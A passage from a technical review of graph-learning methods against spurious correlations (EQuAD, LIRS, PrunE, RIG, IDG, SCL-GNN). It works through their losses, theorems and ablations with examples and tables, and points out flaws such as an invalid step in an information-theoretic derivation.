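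The arithmetic is right if the network has to give both halves the same output. With a shared probability q for the first class, the average loss is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.5. But the loss doesn't require a shared output, and a network that can tell the halves apart can get a much lower loss by outputting 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. So (0.5, 0.5) is the best output for a representation that already lacks S, and the penalty on its own favours a representation that contains S.

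The same calculation for a 90:10 split shows why the example needs equal groups:

| Split | Best shared output | Loss, shared output | Loss, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 90:10 | (0.82, 0.18) | 0.47 | 0.33 |

With a 90:10 split, the best shared output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is no longer neutral, so even a network that ignores S has a target that mostly reflects the majority's spurious pattern. Balancing the groups has the drawback of increasing the benefit of encoding S. In the table, separating the groups lowers the loss by 0.15 at 90:10 and by 0.37 at 50:50.

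### Reweighting graphs and models

Real training sets are closer to the 90:10 case, so EQuAD gives each graph a weight that depends on s, the score for its own label:

w(s) = (1 − s^γ)/γ.

The formula is the generalised cross-entropy loss from *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018). They designed it for data with some wrong labels. In their paper, s is the model's probability for the given label. The loss is 1 − s at γ = 1 and approaches the ordinary −ln s as γ approaches 0. DisC trains with this loss, whereas EQuAD uses its value as a weight, so the graphs with low scores count most.

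For the 90:10 example, the weights are:

| γ | Weight at s = 0.9 | Weight at s = 0.1 | Minority's share of total weight | Best shared output for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no weights | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 56% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.06 | 69% | 0.35 |
| near 0 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 71% | 0.33 |

At γ = 1 the balance is exact, and this holds for any β in the two-piece model, because a share 1 − β of the graphs gets weight β and a share β gets weight 1 − β. Yao and colleagues search values from 0.05 to 0.7 for the penalty, all of which overcorrect in this two-class example. Their synthetic datasets have three classes, however, where a lower γ makes sense. In SPMotif at b = 0.9, removing the correlation means giving the majority a third of the weight. If the scores are exact, γ = 0.3 gives it 32%. (The printed loss lets the weight vary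 by class as well as by graph, but the definition uses only the score for the graph's own label.)

A second set of weights applies to the score matrices, each of which holds the scores from one set of vectors. With vₖ as the validation score of the classifier behind matrix k, its weight is

wₖ = exp(−vₖ/τ) / Σₘ exp(−vₘ/τ).

A classifier with a lower validation score gets more weight because it is presumed to rely less on C. The temperature τ controls how much more weight it gets. With two classifiers scoring 0.40 and 0.50, the lower-scoring one gets 52% of the weight at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.1 and nearly all of it at τ = 0.01. The example command in Yao and colleagues' published code uses τ = 0.01, so a few matrices can easily dominate the rest.

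### The full loss

The complete objective, with K score matrices, is

L = L_GT + λ L_Inv,

where L_GT is the ordinary cross-entropy on the labels and

L_Inv = −(1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ wᵢ wₖ sᵢⱼᵏ log ŝᵢⱼ.

One classifier serves both terms, so a single output has to fit the label and the scores at once. Without the weights, and with one score matrix, this is the same as training on a blended target:

(label + λ × score)/(1 + λ).

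The label term pulls both outputs towards 1, and the penalty pulls them towards 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the blended target for the correct class is 0.99 for a graph that scores 0.9 and 0.92 for one that scores 0.1. Once λ exceeds 1.25, the target for the exceptions falls below one half, which changes their prediction.

To see which features this loss favours, suppose that C determines the label, that there are two balanced classes, and that S matches the label in half of the graphs after reweighting. The scores are still 0.9 and 0.1. The lowest total loss for each representation is:

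| Representation contains | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20 | 1.91 |
| S | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| C and S | 0.18 | 1.38 |

When λ is small, C alone is much better than S alone, and the order reverses at λ = 1.25. But a representation with both features has the lowest loss at every λ above zero, because S helps predict the scores.

This conflicts with the stated purpose of the penalty, which is to maximise H(S|Ĉ), the uncertainty about S given the learned representation Ĉ. Training the encoder to predict the scores reduces that uncertainty. An adversarial version that trains the classifier to predict the scores from the representation, and the encoder to prevent this, would fit the purpose better.

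### Theorem 5.1

Yao and colleagues nevertheless state a guarantee in Theorem 5.1. It assumes that the graphs of each class, sorted by the score for their own label, fall into 2K bins of equal size, and that these bins form K pairs whose average scores lie equally far above and below 0.5. Under these assumptions, they conclude that ordinary training with the penalty has a unique best solution, in which the representation equals the invariant features and is independent of the spurious ones.

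The first half of the proof shows, as in the example, that a representation with only C leads to an output of 0.5 under the penalty. The second half compares this representation with two alternatives, one of which has only S. Counting errors on n graphs, the proof gives the C representation a label risk of 0 and a penalty risk of n, and the S representation a label risk of n and a penalty risk of 0. The C representation therefore has the lower total risk if λ is below 1. The representation that encodes S has the lowest penalty, so the proof relies on the label term to rule it out.

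The other alternative is an encoder that uses C for a random share of the graphs and S for the rest. This leaves out the more natural case of a network that encodes both features of every graph, which had the lowest loss in the table above, so the uniqueness claim doesn't follow. In 2025 Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a later penalty of the same form has other solutions that exploit spurious features. They suggested an extra term that pushes the outputs towards uniform, but it made no significant difference in their experiments.

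The symmetry condition is also hard to meet. In a two-class problem, it requires the average score for class +1 to be 0.5 among the graphs of each class. But calibrated scores for a class are higher on average among graphs of that class, unless all the scores are the same. So the condition can hold in the unweighted data only if S carries no information about the label. Otherwise, the reweighting has to create the balance.

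With three classes, the scores may not lie on both sides of 0.5. At b = 0.8, a perfect classifier using the SPMotif base would give a graph's own label a score of 0.8 or 0.1, which is roughly symmetric. At b = 0.4, it would give 0.4 or 0.3, both below 0.5. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their plots, with some symmetry around 0.5 at b = 0.8 and poorly separated, asymmetric scores for some classes at b = 0.4. They give this as a reason for using two kinds of weights.

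### The derivation behind the penalty

The penalty comes from an attempt to make Ĉ independent of the environment E. Yao and colleagues assume that a function f⁻¹ can recover the environment from S and C under FIIF, and argue as follows:

- I(E;Ĉ) = I(f⁻¹(S,Ĉ);Ĉ)
- ≤ I(S,Ĉ;Ĉ)
- = I(S;Ĉ) + I(Ĉ;Ĉ|S)
- ≤ H(S) − H(S|Ĉ)

The last step of this derivation is invalid, so it doesn't show that maximising H(S|Ĉ) lowers an upper bound on I(E;Ĉ). The last line equals I(S;Ĉ), which is the third line without the term I(Ĉ;Ĉ|S). That term equals H(Ĉ|S), which is never negative, so dropping it lowers the expression or leaves it unchanged. The paper justifies the step by noting that the term is positive, but that is why the inequality fails. For example, if Ĉ is a fair coin flip unrelated to S, the third line is 1 bit and the fourth is 0.

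Keeping the term is valid but not useful, because the third line is then H(Ĉ), which can only be reduced by discarding information of every kind, including information about C.

The conclusion can fail as well. Let C and E be independent fair coin flips, and let S record whether they are equal. A network that sees both C and S can work out E. If its representation consists of E alone, it shares 1 bit with the environment and none with S, so I(S;Ĉ) is not an upper bound on I(E;Ĉ). (The first line of the derivation fails here too, because it puts the learned Ĉ in the place of the true C.)

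Maximising H(S|Ĉ) over the whole training set is also too strict. C and S share 0.17 bits of information in the running example, so a representation independent of S could not contain C. The goal makes more sense within each class, where the two flips are independent, or after reweighting removes the correlation between S and the label. Experiments are needed to determine whether EQuAD achieves it.

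### The reweighted loss without the penalty

The most informative ablation replaces the full objective with an ordinary label loss that weights each graph by w(s) and has no penalty. Yao and colleagues used this simpler loss on two-piece graphs because they found the full objective hard to optimise there. The table compares the two losses on two-piece graphs and on three drug datasets whose test molecules differ from the training set in assay, scaffold or size. The drug scores are AUC values, the chance that the model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one.

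| Dataset | Label loss plus penalty | Reweighted label loss only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-piece {0.8, 0.7} | 82.03 | 82.76 |
| Two-piece {0.8, 0.9} | 54.36 | 75.81 |
| Two-piece {0.7, 0.9} | 44.69 | 71.95 |
| EC50, assay | 79.36 | 79.14 |
| EC50, scaffold | 68.12 | 67.36 |
| EC50, size | 66.37 | 64.48 |

In the two settings where S is the stronger predictor, the penalty version was only two or three points better than ERM, which scored 51.4% and 42.7%. The large gains came from reweighting alone. Yao and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to small batches, in which graphs that follow the spurious pattern outnumber the others and the two terms of the loss produce conflicting gradients. Training on all the graphs at once might help, but would take too much memory for large datasets. The incentive to encode S might also explain the failure, and larger batches would not remove that incentive.

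The reweighted loss is much easier to justify. If the scores are calibrated and γ = 1, S matches the label in half of the weighted data whatever β was, while C still matches it 80% of the time. Reweighting therefore has the same effect as refitting at β = 0.5, without the need to collect a balanced dataset.

The reweighting works only if the infomax vectors leave out C. Suppose a two-class classifier gives graphs with certain features a probability p of being active. The active graphs then get weight 1 − p and the inactive ones get weight p, so both groups have the same total weight, p(1 − p). The features the classifier used then no longer predict the label. If the vectors also encode the functional group, the weights remove its correlation with activity too, and the final network has nothing left to learn. Because of its flaw, Theorem 4.1 does not rule out that the vectors contain both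 features. The good results on the two-piece graphs suggest that the vectors contained little of C there.

### Evidence for the penalty

EQuAD does use the penalty on SPMotif, where it clearly beat ERM. Yao and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of the final networks' representations differed between training and validation graphs. The difference was smaller with EQuAD than with ERM in all three classes. In two-dimensional plots of the training graphs, those that followed the spurious pattern overlapped more with the exceptions of the same class under EQuAD than under ERM, although both networks had training accuracy above 90%. These results are consistent with EQuAD's representation containing less of S, but neither measures how well a classifier could recover S from it.

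It is unclear why a penalty that rewards encoding S would help. One possibility is that soft targets prevent very confident predictions, much as the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues did, and so make the network more likely to learn the motif. A useful control would replace the scores with the same constant target for every graph. If accuracy stayed as high, the benefit would not come from the information in the scores.

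Across five datasets, the best λ was generally below 0.1, and performance dropped sharply when λ was 1 or more. Yao and colleagues take this as support for their theory, in which a large λ maximises the uncertainty about S until the network guesses at random. But a network that copies the scores would also do badly on test data. Checking the network's outputs on the training data would distinguish the two explanations, since they would be nearly uniform if it guesses at random and close to the scores if it copies them.

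### Several score matrices and a fresh encoder

On the drug data, Yao and colleagues tested whether several score matrices work better than one:

| Scores in the penalty | EC50, assay | EC50, scaffold | EC50, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, weighted by validation score | 79.36 | 68.12 | 66.37 |
| Several, plain average | 78.03 | 67.45 | 66.13 |
| One matrix | 77.46 | 67.68 | 66.02 |

Weighted matrices did best on all three datasets, but their lead over a single matrix was 1.9 points on the assay split and less than half a point on the other two. Each figure comes from only three runs. The unweighted average did slightly worse than a single matrix on the scaffold split, so the benefit may depend on the weights. The choice of γ and τ mattered more on that split, where the best and worst settings differed by 3.67%.

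Another ablation used the infomax vectors for the final prediction instead of training a new encoder. Even with the decorrelation loss, test accuracy was low, and worse than with a new encoder. This fits the earlier SPMotif probe and explains why the third step has to train a new encoder on the graphs, since no loss can recover information missing from the vectors.

### Where labels and validation data come back in

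Yao and colleagues present EQuAD as free of assumptions about how strongly S and the label correlate. This is accurate for the encoding step, which never uses the labels. The quantifying step does use them, which is harmless if the vectors contain only S, but if they also contain C, the scores will reflect C too.

Training on labels can also hide a spurious pattern. In 2025 Yao and colleagues pointed out that a classifier trained on labels gives no distinctive score to a pattern that is equally common in two classes. The reweighting then has nothing to correct, because the pattern doesn't predict the label in the pooled data. But the scores can also miss a pattern that is correlated with the label in opposite directions in two environments, because pooling the data cancels the correlations out.

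Validation data have a larger role. EQuAD keeps the score matrices whose classifiers have the lowest validation scores, and weights them by those scores. Whether this rule finds S depends on the validation set. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers trained on two-piece graphs with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1:

| β in validation | Vectors contain S | Vectors contain C | Vectors contain neither |
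|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 80% | 50% |

If the validation set is a random part of the training data, as in the first row, the rule selects useless vectors and rejects the ones the method needs. In the second row, which describes SPMotif's validation data, the rule avoids C but doesn't distinguish S from noise. It reliably selects S only in the last row, where the correlation has reversed.

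Choosing between the two losses also requires outside information. Yao and colleagues recommend the reweighted loss when the bias is high. On the two-piece data with the strongest bias relative to C, the wrong choice lowered the score by 27 points, while on the drug data the penalty version was slightly better. A chemist would need either a rough idea of the correlation strength or validation molecules in which the correlation differs from that in the training set.

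## Later methods that find and remove the spurious part

EQuAD has two weak points. Its infomax vectors may contain some of the invariant features C along with the spurious features S, and its scores come from a classifier trained on the labels. LIRS, a 2025 successor by Yao and colleagues, changes both steps. Yao and colleagues also give a new argument for learning S first, which applies even when the strength of the spurious correlation stays the same.

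### Learning only some of the invariant features

A graph can have several invariant features. For example, a molecule might block HIV through several functional groups that act on different parts of the virus. If one group is enough to predict the training labels, a model can satisfy the IRM or V-REx penalty using that group alone, and it will then fail on a molecule that has only the others. Yao and colleagues suggest that a method would keep more of the invariant features if it started from everything ERM learns and removed the spurious ones.

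They tested this on a version of SPMotif in which each training graph has three invariant motifs attached to its base. They randomly removed two of the three motifs from the test graphs that a model classified correctly, and measured how much the probability of the correct label changed. A model that recognises all the motifs should be nearly as confident with one as with three. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the observed changes and zero change. In its usual form, this distance is the average size of the change.

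| Method | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| V-REx | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GREA | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GIL | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| LIRS | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A model that used only the base would get a perfect score of zero on this test, since removing motifs would not affect it. Yao and colleagues therefore also compared test accuracy. LIRS was more accurate at every correlation strength from 0.4 to 0.9, and its accuracy fell less as the correlation grew, so it is unlikely that LIRS ignored the motifs. But a network can also lose confidence for a reason unrelated to what it has learned. These networks average their node vectors, and with 5-node motifs on a 15-node base, removing two motifs reduces the motif share of the average from a half to a quarter.

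A second dataset had two classes with two motifs each. Half of the training graphs contained both motifs of their class and half contained only one, while every test graph contained one. LIRS beat EQuAD by 1.1 to 1.5 points, but at the two higher correlation strengths this difference was well within the variation between runs. Training on this dataset also favors learning both motifs, whatever the method, because a network that detected only one per class would miss the motif in a quarter of the training graphs.

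The supporting proofs do not establish the claim. They model the label as a sum of invariant features plus noise. The argument is that IRMv1 and V-REx settle on this sum, and that different feature values can add up to the same total. But if the features are independent, leaving one out raises the error by that feature's variance, so using all of them lowers the training loss. A subset is enough only when the features repeat the same information, as several motifs of one class do, and then ERM's loss doesn't favor learning the rest any more than IRM's does. The last stage of LIRS also trains a new network from scratch with a penalty, rather than subtracting anything from a trained ERM network, so any advantage has to come from that penalty or from the training dynamics.

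### Biased infomax

Ordinary infomax rewards the graph vector for sharing information with every node. Biased infomax rewards it for information shared with spurious nodes and penalises it for information shared with invariant ones. For each graph G, it maximises

(1/|G|) · [ Σ I(h(v); h(G)) over spurious nodes − Σ I(h(v); h(G)) over invariant nodes ].

This repairs the gap in EQuAD's Theorem 4.1, provided that the training procedure knows which nodes are which. Take the earlier example where C and S are unrelated, each of 15 base nodes has 0.3 bits about S, and each of 5 motif nodes has 0.6 bits about C. The table gives the total in bits for three possible graph vectors:

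| Objective | S only | C only | C and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary infomax | 4.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Biased, all 5 motif nodes penalised | 4.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| Biased, 3 motif and 2 base nodes penalised | 3.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 |
| Biased, 2 motif and 3 base nodes penalised | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Biased, 12 base nodes penalised | −2.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

With the correct nodes, S alone is the best choice however much room the graph vector has. The base doesn't even have to be the larger part. If the motif had 20 nodes and the base 5, S alone would score 1.5 and C alone −12. (The published proof is less convincing than this arithmetic, because it takes for granted that some assignment of plus and minus signs to the nodes produces purely spurious features.)

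In real data nobody has marked the invariant nodes, so LIRS has to guess which they are. It trains GSAT, a graph network that learns to predict the label from as little of the graph as possible, and treats the 8 or 12 edges that GSAT scores highest as the invariant subgraph. Yao and colleagues show that each misplaced node changes the objective by twice its mutual information with the graph vector, because the node's term switches sign. In the example, the objective still favours S alone when two of the five penalised nodes are wrong, but favours a vector with both features when three are wrong. If the guess consists of 12 base nodes, the objective favours C alone, and the later stages then remove the functional group.

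LIRS includes a counterfactual check that is meant to limit the damage from wrong guesses. It deletes the guessed subgraph and measures how much the predicted probability of the correct label falls. If the drop exceeds a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, LIRS uses biased infomax for that graph, and otherwise it uses the ordinary version. This works against random errors, since deleting a few irrelevant atoms hardly changes the prediction.

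Passing the check shows only that the predictor relied on the subgraph, so the check does not detect when an explainer has learned the wrong feature. Suppose GSAT's predictor follows the scaffold in the two-piece model with β = 0.1. Deleting the scaffold lowers the predictor's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 in the graphs where S matches the label, so the wrong guess passes. Deleting the functional group does not change its confidence, so a correct guess would fail.

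This is a realistic worry when S is the better predictor. Halder and colleagues tested GSAT on two-piece graphs and report 46.7% accuracy in the {0.8, 0.9} setting, below ERM's 50.8%. EQuAD's encoding step avoided the problem by never using the labels, but LIRS reintroduces it by using GSAT, which trains on them.

The synthetic experiments don't show how much this matters. On the SPMotif datasets, which presumably include the motif-removal test, LIRS used the true motif nodes instead of the nodes GSAT predicts. None of the methods it was compared with is designed to use that information. The published running times list no time for marking nodes on GOOD-Motif, another synthetic dataset, so those experiments probably used the true nodes too.

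### Clusters instead of label scores

Proposition 2 in the LIRS paper explains how EQuAD's scores can mislead when the same spurious pattern occurs in several classes. Suppose there are two scaffolds, A and B, and equally many active and inactive molecules. A share p of the inactive molecules and a share q of the active ones have scaffold A. A least-squares fit then gives these scores for being active:

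- scaffold A: q/(p + q)
- scaffold B: (1 − q)/(2 − p − q)

If p = q = 0.9, the scores for scaffolds A and B are both 0.5, although A is nine times as common as B. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the scores are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, so an inactive molecule's score for its own label is 0.4 if it has A and 0.8 if it has B. The scores therefore make A look like the exception among inactive molecules, even though most of them have it.

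EQuAD's reweighting still partly works here. With γ = 1, scaffold A gets 82% of the weight in both classes, so it no longer predicts the label. But scaffold B gets only 18%, and a model trained with so little weight on B may do badly on test molecules where B is common.

LIRS replaces the label scores in four steps:

1. Within each class, k-means sorts the graphs into 3, 5 or 10 clusters according to their biased infomax vectors.
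2. A linear classifier learns to predict the cluster from the vectors. Its probabilities sⱼ are the new scores.
3. A new network gets two outputs, one for the label and one for the cluster.
4. The network trains on the ordinary label loss plus λ times the penalty −w Σⱼ sⱼ log ŝⱼ, where ŝⱼ is its predicted probability of cluster j.

The weight is w = (1 − s^γ)/γ, as in EQuAD, but s is now the score for the graph's own cluster. Yao and colleagues intend this to reduce the weight of common patterns and raise that of rare ones, but it is hard to see why it would. K-means separates its clusters by flat boundaries, which a linear classifier can reproduce, so a typical member of a small cluster can score as close to 1 as a typical member of a large one. The formula mainly favours graphs near a boundary. With γ = 0.5, a graph with a score of 0.6 counts 45 times as much as one with 0.99, whatever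 the sizes of their clusters. The proof that the penalty leads to invariant features assumes that reweighting has made the clusters equal.

Like EQuAD's penalty, the one in LIRS rewards a network for encoding S, since S helps to predict the cluster. In EQuAD, the label and the scores at least compete for a single output, but LIRS removes that conflict by using a separate output for the cluster. Perhaps the penalty helps because the network keeps learning from it once the label loss is small, and some of what it learns concerns the motifs. An experiment with arbitrary cluster labels could test this.

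The within-class version did better in the ablations. Yao and colleagues replaced each of the two changes with its EQuAD counterpart on an HIV drug dataset and on GOOD-Motif, where a motif sets the label and the test graphs have either a new type of base or a different size. Both replacements lowered the score in all four tests. On a poster about the method, they call the within-class loss more crucial than biased infomax.

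The within-class loss made a large difference on the size version of GOOD-Motif, where LIRS scored 75% and EQuAD 60%. Yao and colleagues explain that each spurious pattern there is about equally correlated with every label. That leaves hardly any spurious correlation to remove, so the gain seems to come from coping with unfamiliar graph sizes and is little evidence of how LIRS handles a strong correlation.

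### Pruning uninformative edges

PrunE drops the infomax stage. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, observe that methods that look for the invariant subgraph often discard part of it. Most spurious edges carry little information about the label, so they should be easier to identify than the invariant ones. PrunE tries to remove them and relies on ordinary training to keep whatever is informative.

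A small network gives every edge e a probability p(e) of staying in the graph, and a second network predicts the label from the edges that remain. The loss has three terms:

L = L_GT + λ₁ (kept edges/|E| − η)² + λ₂ · average of |p(e) − ε| over the K% of edges with the lowest p(e).

L_GT is the usual label loss and |E| is the number of edges. The second term is a size budget that pushes the share of kept edges towards η, usually 0.5, 0.75 or 0.85. The third term pushes the least likely edges towards ε = 1/|E|, which is close to zero. The second term has a much larger weight than the third, with λ₁ at 10 or 40 and λ₂ at 0.1 or less.

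According to the theory, only the invariant subgraph remains at the optimum, but this conflicts with the budget. For a molecule with 40 edges, 6 of them in the functional group, and η = 0.75, the budget is 30 edges. The proof keeps the 6 edges and gives each of 24 others a probability of 1/40, for an expected total of 6.6. With λ₁ = 10, missing the budget by this much adds 3.4 to the loss, whereas keeping 30 edges adds at most 0.1 through the third term. The best solution therefore keeps about 24 scaffold edges.

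A second theorem bounds the gap between training and test error in the choice of edges by 2(c|G_s| + 1)M, where |G_s| is the size of the spurious subgraph, c is a constant and M shrinks to zero as the two samples grow. The bound suggests that removing spurious edges helps. It also implies that the gap disappears with enough data, as expected when the distribution doesn't change. This result relies on assuming that the loss on spurious edges is a fixed multiple of the loss on invariant ones in both training and test, which rules out the shift the method is meant to handle.

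The measurements are more informative. On GOOD-Motif, Yao and colleagues ranked the edges by probability and checked how many of the lowest-ranked ones really belonged to the base. The last column, which follows from their precision and recall figures, shows what a random choice would give:

| Test shift | Base edges in the lowest 10% | Base edges in the lowest 50% | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
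| New base | 100% | 90% | about 65% |
| Different size | 92% | 98% | about 94% |

The ranking is clearly useful with new bases. In the size version, the base is so large that almost any edge belongs to it, and the lowest-ranked tenth of edges contains slightly more motif edges than a random tenth would. The figures imply that about one motif edge in seven falls in that tenth, while nearly all the others rank in the top half. Perhaps the selector fails completely on a minority of graphs.

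Removing either regularising term lowered accuracy, and removing the size budget lowered it more. The budget also has to be large enough to keep the whole motif. With new bases, where the base makes up roughly half of the graph, the method removed part of the motif and failed at η = 0.5, but it worked at 0.75 or more. A user therefore needs only a rough upper limit on the size of the invariant part, which is easy to give for a small functional group. PrunE is also simpler to run than LIRS because it avoids a search over nearly 100 combinations of settings, and it trained about three times as fast on a dataset about the blood–brain barrier.

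Strong spurious correlations are harder to deal with. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious edges may remain after pruning because they correlate strongly with the label, but consider this acceptable as long as the invariant subgraph remains too. However, a classifier given both parts can still rely on the scaffold, as the Waterbirds networks relied on the background although they could recognise the birds. In the two-piece model with β = 0.1, both pieces are informative, so pruning need not remove S, and ordinary training on the remaining graph still produces a classifier that relies on it. If the budget allowed only one piece, the label loss would favour S.

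The proof that PrunE keeps the invariant subgraph assumes that C is more informative than S, which is always true in GOOD-Motif. On a version of that dataset where the correlation between base and label changes at test time, PrunE reached 90% and ERM 81%. Yao and colleagues did not test PrunE on two-piece graphs, where S can be the better predictor.

### Unique and redundant information

Redundancy-guided invariant graph learning (RIG), which Halder and colleagues presented in December 2025, addresses this case directly. It uses partial information decomposition, the split into unique, redundant and synergistic information that revealed the double counting in Theorem 4.1. The part unique to C is the smallest value of I(Y;C|S) among all joint distributions that match the real one in how Y relates to C and how Y relates to S. Subtracting this value from I(Y;C) gives the redundant part, and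 what remains of the total after removing the unique and redundant parts is synergy.

As an example of FIIF, let Y = C and S = C + N, where N is normally distributed noise. All the information S carries about the label is then redundant, and it amounts to 0.5 bits if C and N both have variance 1.

For PIIF, let Y = C + N₁ and S = Y + N₂, where C and N₁ have variance 1 and N₂ has variance 0.25. C then has 0.50 bits of information about the label Y, and S has 1.58. The decomposition gives 0.50 bits of redundant information, 1.08 unique to S, none unique to C, and 0.08 of synergy. C has no unique information because adding noise to S could reproduce C's relation to the label.

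Halder and colleagues use these cases to make two criticisms of the second version of CIGA, and both seem right. This version also maximises the information in the estimated spurious subgraph, on the condition that it doesn't exceed the information in the invariant one. Under FIIF, the true S has no unique information, so a method that tries to increase the total information can pull part of C into the spurious subgraph. Under PIIF, the condition is false whenever S is the better predictor, and enforcing it can push part of S into the invariant subgraph.

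RIG rewards only the redundant part. With Ĝ_c and Ĝ_s as the estimated invariant and spurious subgraphs, it maximises

I(Y;Ĝ_c) + Red(Y:Ĝ_c,Ĝ_s),

subject to the same matching constraint as GALA. Without the constraint, this objective would not find C when S is stronger. Redundancy is symmetric, so exchanging the two subgraphs leaves it unchanged and only the first term differs:

| Example | Correct split | Subgraphs exchanged |
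|---|---|---|
| Normal variables, PIIF, as above | 1.00 bits | 2.08 bits |
| Two-piece model, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 0.56 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Two-piece model, α = 0.2, β = 0.3 | 0.40 bits | 0.24 bits |

The matching constraint therefore has to distinguish C from S. It uses an ERM assistant that should rely on S, and Halder and colleagues list this dependence among RIG's limitations.

Redundant information is also difficult to estimate, so RIG alternates between two training steps after a warm-up on the label loss:

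1. With the split held fixed, two encoders learn to turn the two subgraphs into the same vector, and a classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious subgraph's version of it.
2. With those parts held fixed, the split and the main classifier train on the label loss, the spurious branch's label loss and GALA's contrastive loss.

The first step approximates a lower bound on redundancy. This bound is the most information about the label that any quantity computable from either subgraph alone can carry. In the two-piece model with the correct split, the bound is zero because C and S occur in all four combinations, so only a constant can be computed with certainty from either one. The true redundancy, however, is 0.28 bits at β = 0.1. RIG replaces exact equality with a penalty on the difference between the two vectors, which relaxes the bound in a way that is hard to interpret. The exact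 bound becomes positive when both subgraphs contain parts of the same piece, so maximising it can favour an incorrect split.

The measurements support this. On two-piece graphs at {0.8, 0.9}, RIG's spurious subgraph predicted the test labels with 57% accuracy, where chance is 33%. The spurious piece is unrelated to the label in the test set, so this subgraph must contain some of the invariant piece. The redundancy of 0.14 bits between the two branches also seems to be a sign of leakage, although Halder and colleagues take it as a sign that RIG separates the pieces well.

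The main classifier still reached 77.8%, compared with 76.5% for GALA. Accuracy was 77.0% without the first step, which trains the redundancy encoders for their purpose, and 76.7% without the warm-up. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Most of RIG's accuracy in this setting probably comes from the matching it shares with GALA.

### Distribution shift and feature importance as signals

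In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose IDG, a method for finding the invariant subgraph without environments or an invariance penalty. It is based on the idea that causal subgraphs vary less between environments than the rest of the graph. For example, the same few functional groups occur in many collections of molecules, while the scaffolds differ.

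They state this as a theorem, but it assumes that changes of environment affect the spurious part more than the causal part, which is close to the conclusion. The theorem's other claim is that the causal subgraph shifts less than any alternative. An empty subgraph doesn't shift at all, so this can be true only if the subgraph is also required to predict the label.

The criterion also depends on how often each subgraph occurs, not on its relation to the label. In the two-piece model, S is +1 in half of the graphs whatever β is, so its distribution never changes and the criterion cannot distinguish it from C. The idea is better suited to new scaffolds than to familiar ones whose correlation with activity has changed.

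Qiu and colleagues measure the shift by the length of the vector that the network computes for a graph. When they randomly replaced a larger share of the edges, the vectors became shorter and accuracy fell. They argue that the weight matrices of a trained network strongly amplify only a few directions, and that unfamiliar inputs have only small components in those directions. IDG therefore looks for subgraphs with long vectors, which should help it avoid unusual structures. But a scaffold shared by most of the active training molecules appears often in the training data, so its vector may be as long as that of the functional group.

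SCL-GNN, a method for node classification from March 2026, looks for spurious features inside a trained network. Zhang and Dai (2026), in *SCL-GNN*, combine two measurements for each node. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures any statistical dependence between the node's representation and its predicted class scores, including nonlinear dependence. Grad-CAM, a method for explaining predictions, uses gradients to measure how much the representation influences those scores. The penalty for a node is

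max(0, HSIC − importance),

so it is large when a representation goes along with the prediction but has little influence on it. A separate module learns to reduce this penalty and adjusts the network's weights, using unlabelled nodes as well as labelled ones.

This definition of a spurious feature differs from the usual one. If a network has learned to classify molecules by their scaffold, the scaffold strongly influences its predictions. The scaffold's importance is then high and the penalty is low, so the method could overlook the most harmful case. Training can also reduce the penalty by making a spurious feature more important instead of removing the feature.

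The experiments give some evidence that the method works better than this suggests. In citation networks with artificial spurious features, the adjusted network gave these features a lower median weight than the genuine ones. The spurious features' weights also varied more, which Zhang and Dai take as a sign of reliable mitigation, but it could equally mean that a few spurious features kept large weights. Excluding either the high-dependence or the low-importance correlations from training reduced accuracy, so both measurements seem to contribute.

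### What each method has to assume

None of these methods avoids assumptions about the data, but they differ in which ones a user could defend:

| Method | Size | Strength of the correlation | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRS | a large spurious part helps when the check rejects the explainer's guess | the explainer must find C, which is harder when S predicts better | known invariant nodes, or GSAT |
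| PrunE | the invariant part must fit within the budget | C must be more informative than S | none |
| RIG | a suitable share of edges to keep | none directly, but the assistant must rely on S | an ERM assistant |
| IDG | none stated | none stated | S must vary more than C between environments |
| SCL-GNN | none stated | the network must not rely heavily on S | a measure of importance |

LIRS and RIG both rely on a model trained with labels, but LIRS needs its explainer to select C, while RIG needs its assistant to follow S. In the two-piece model with α = 0.2, an ordinary network follows S at β = 0.1, which suits RIG, and C at β = 0.3, which suits LIRS. The division is less sharp in practice, because GSAT is not an ordinary network and simplicity bias can lead an assistant to follow a weaker S. But the pooled data again give no basis for choosing between the two methods.

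The relative size of the spurious part seems to affect which method does better. When Yao and colleagues compared PrunE with LIRS on GOOD-Motif, PrunE led by 91% to 76% on test graphs with new bases, but LIRS led by 75% to 67% in the size version. They attribute this to the share of the graph that the motif occupies. A large base suits infomax but leaves PrunE with more edges to remove. If LIRS did use the true motif nodes in these tests, the comparison overstates how well LIRS would do with an explainer.

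## Adapting to the correlation instead of discarding the feature

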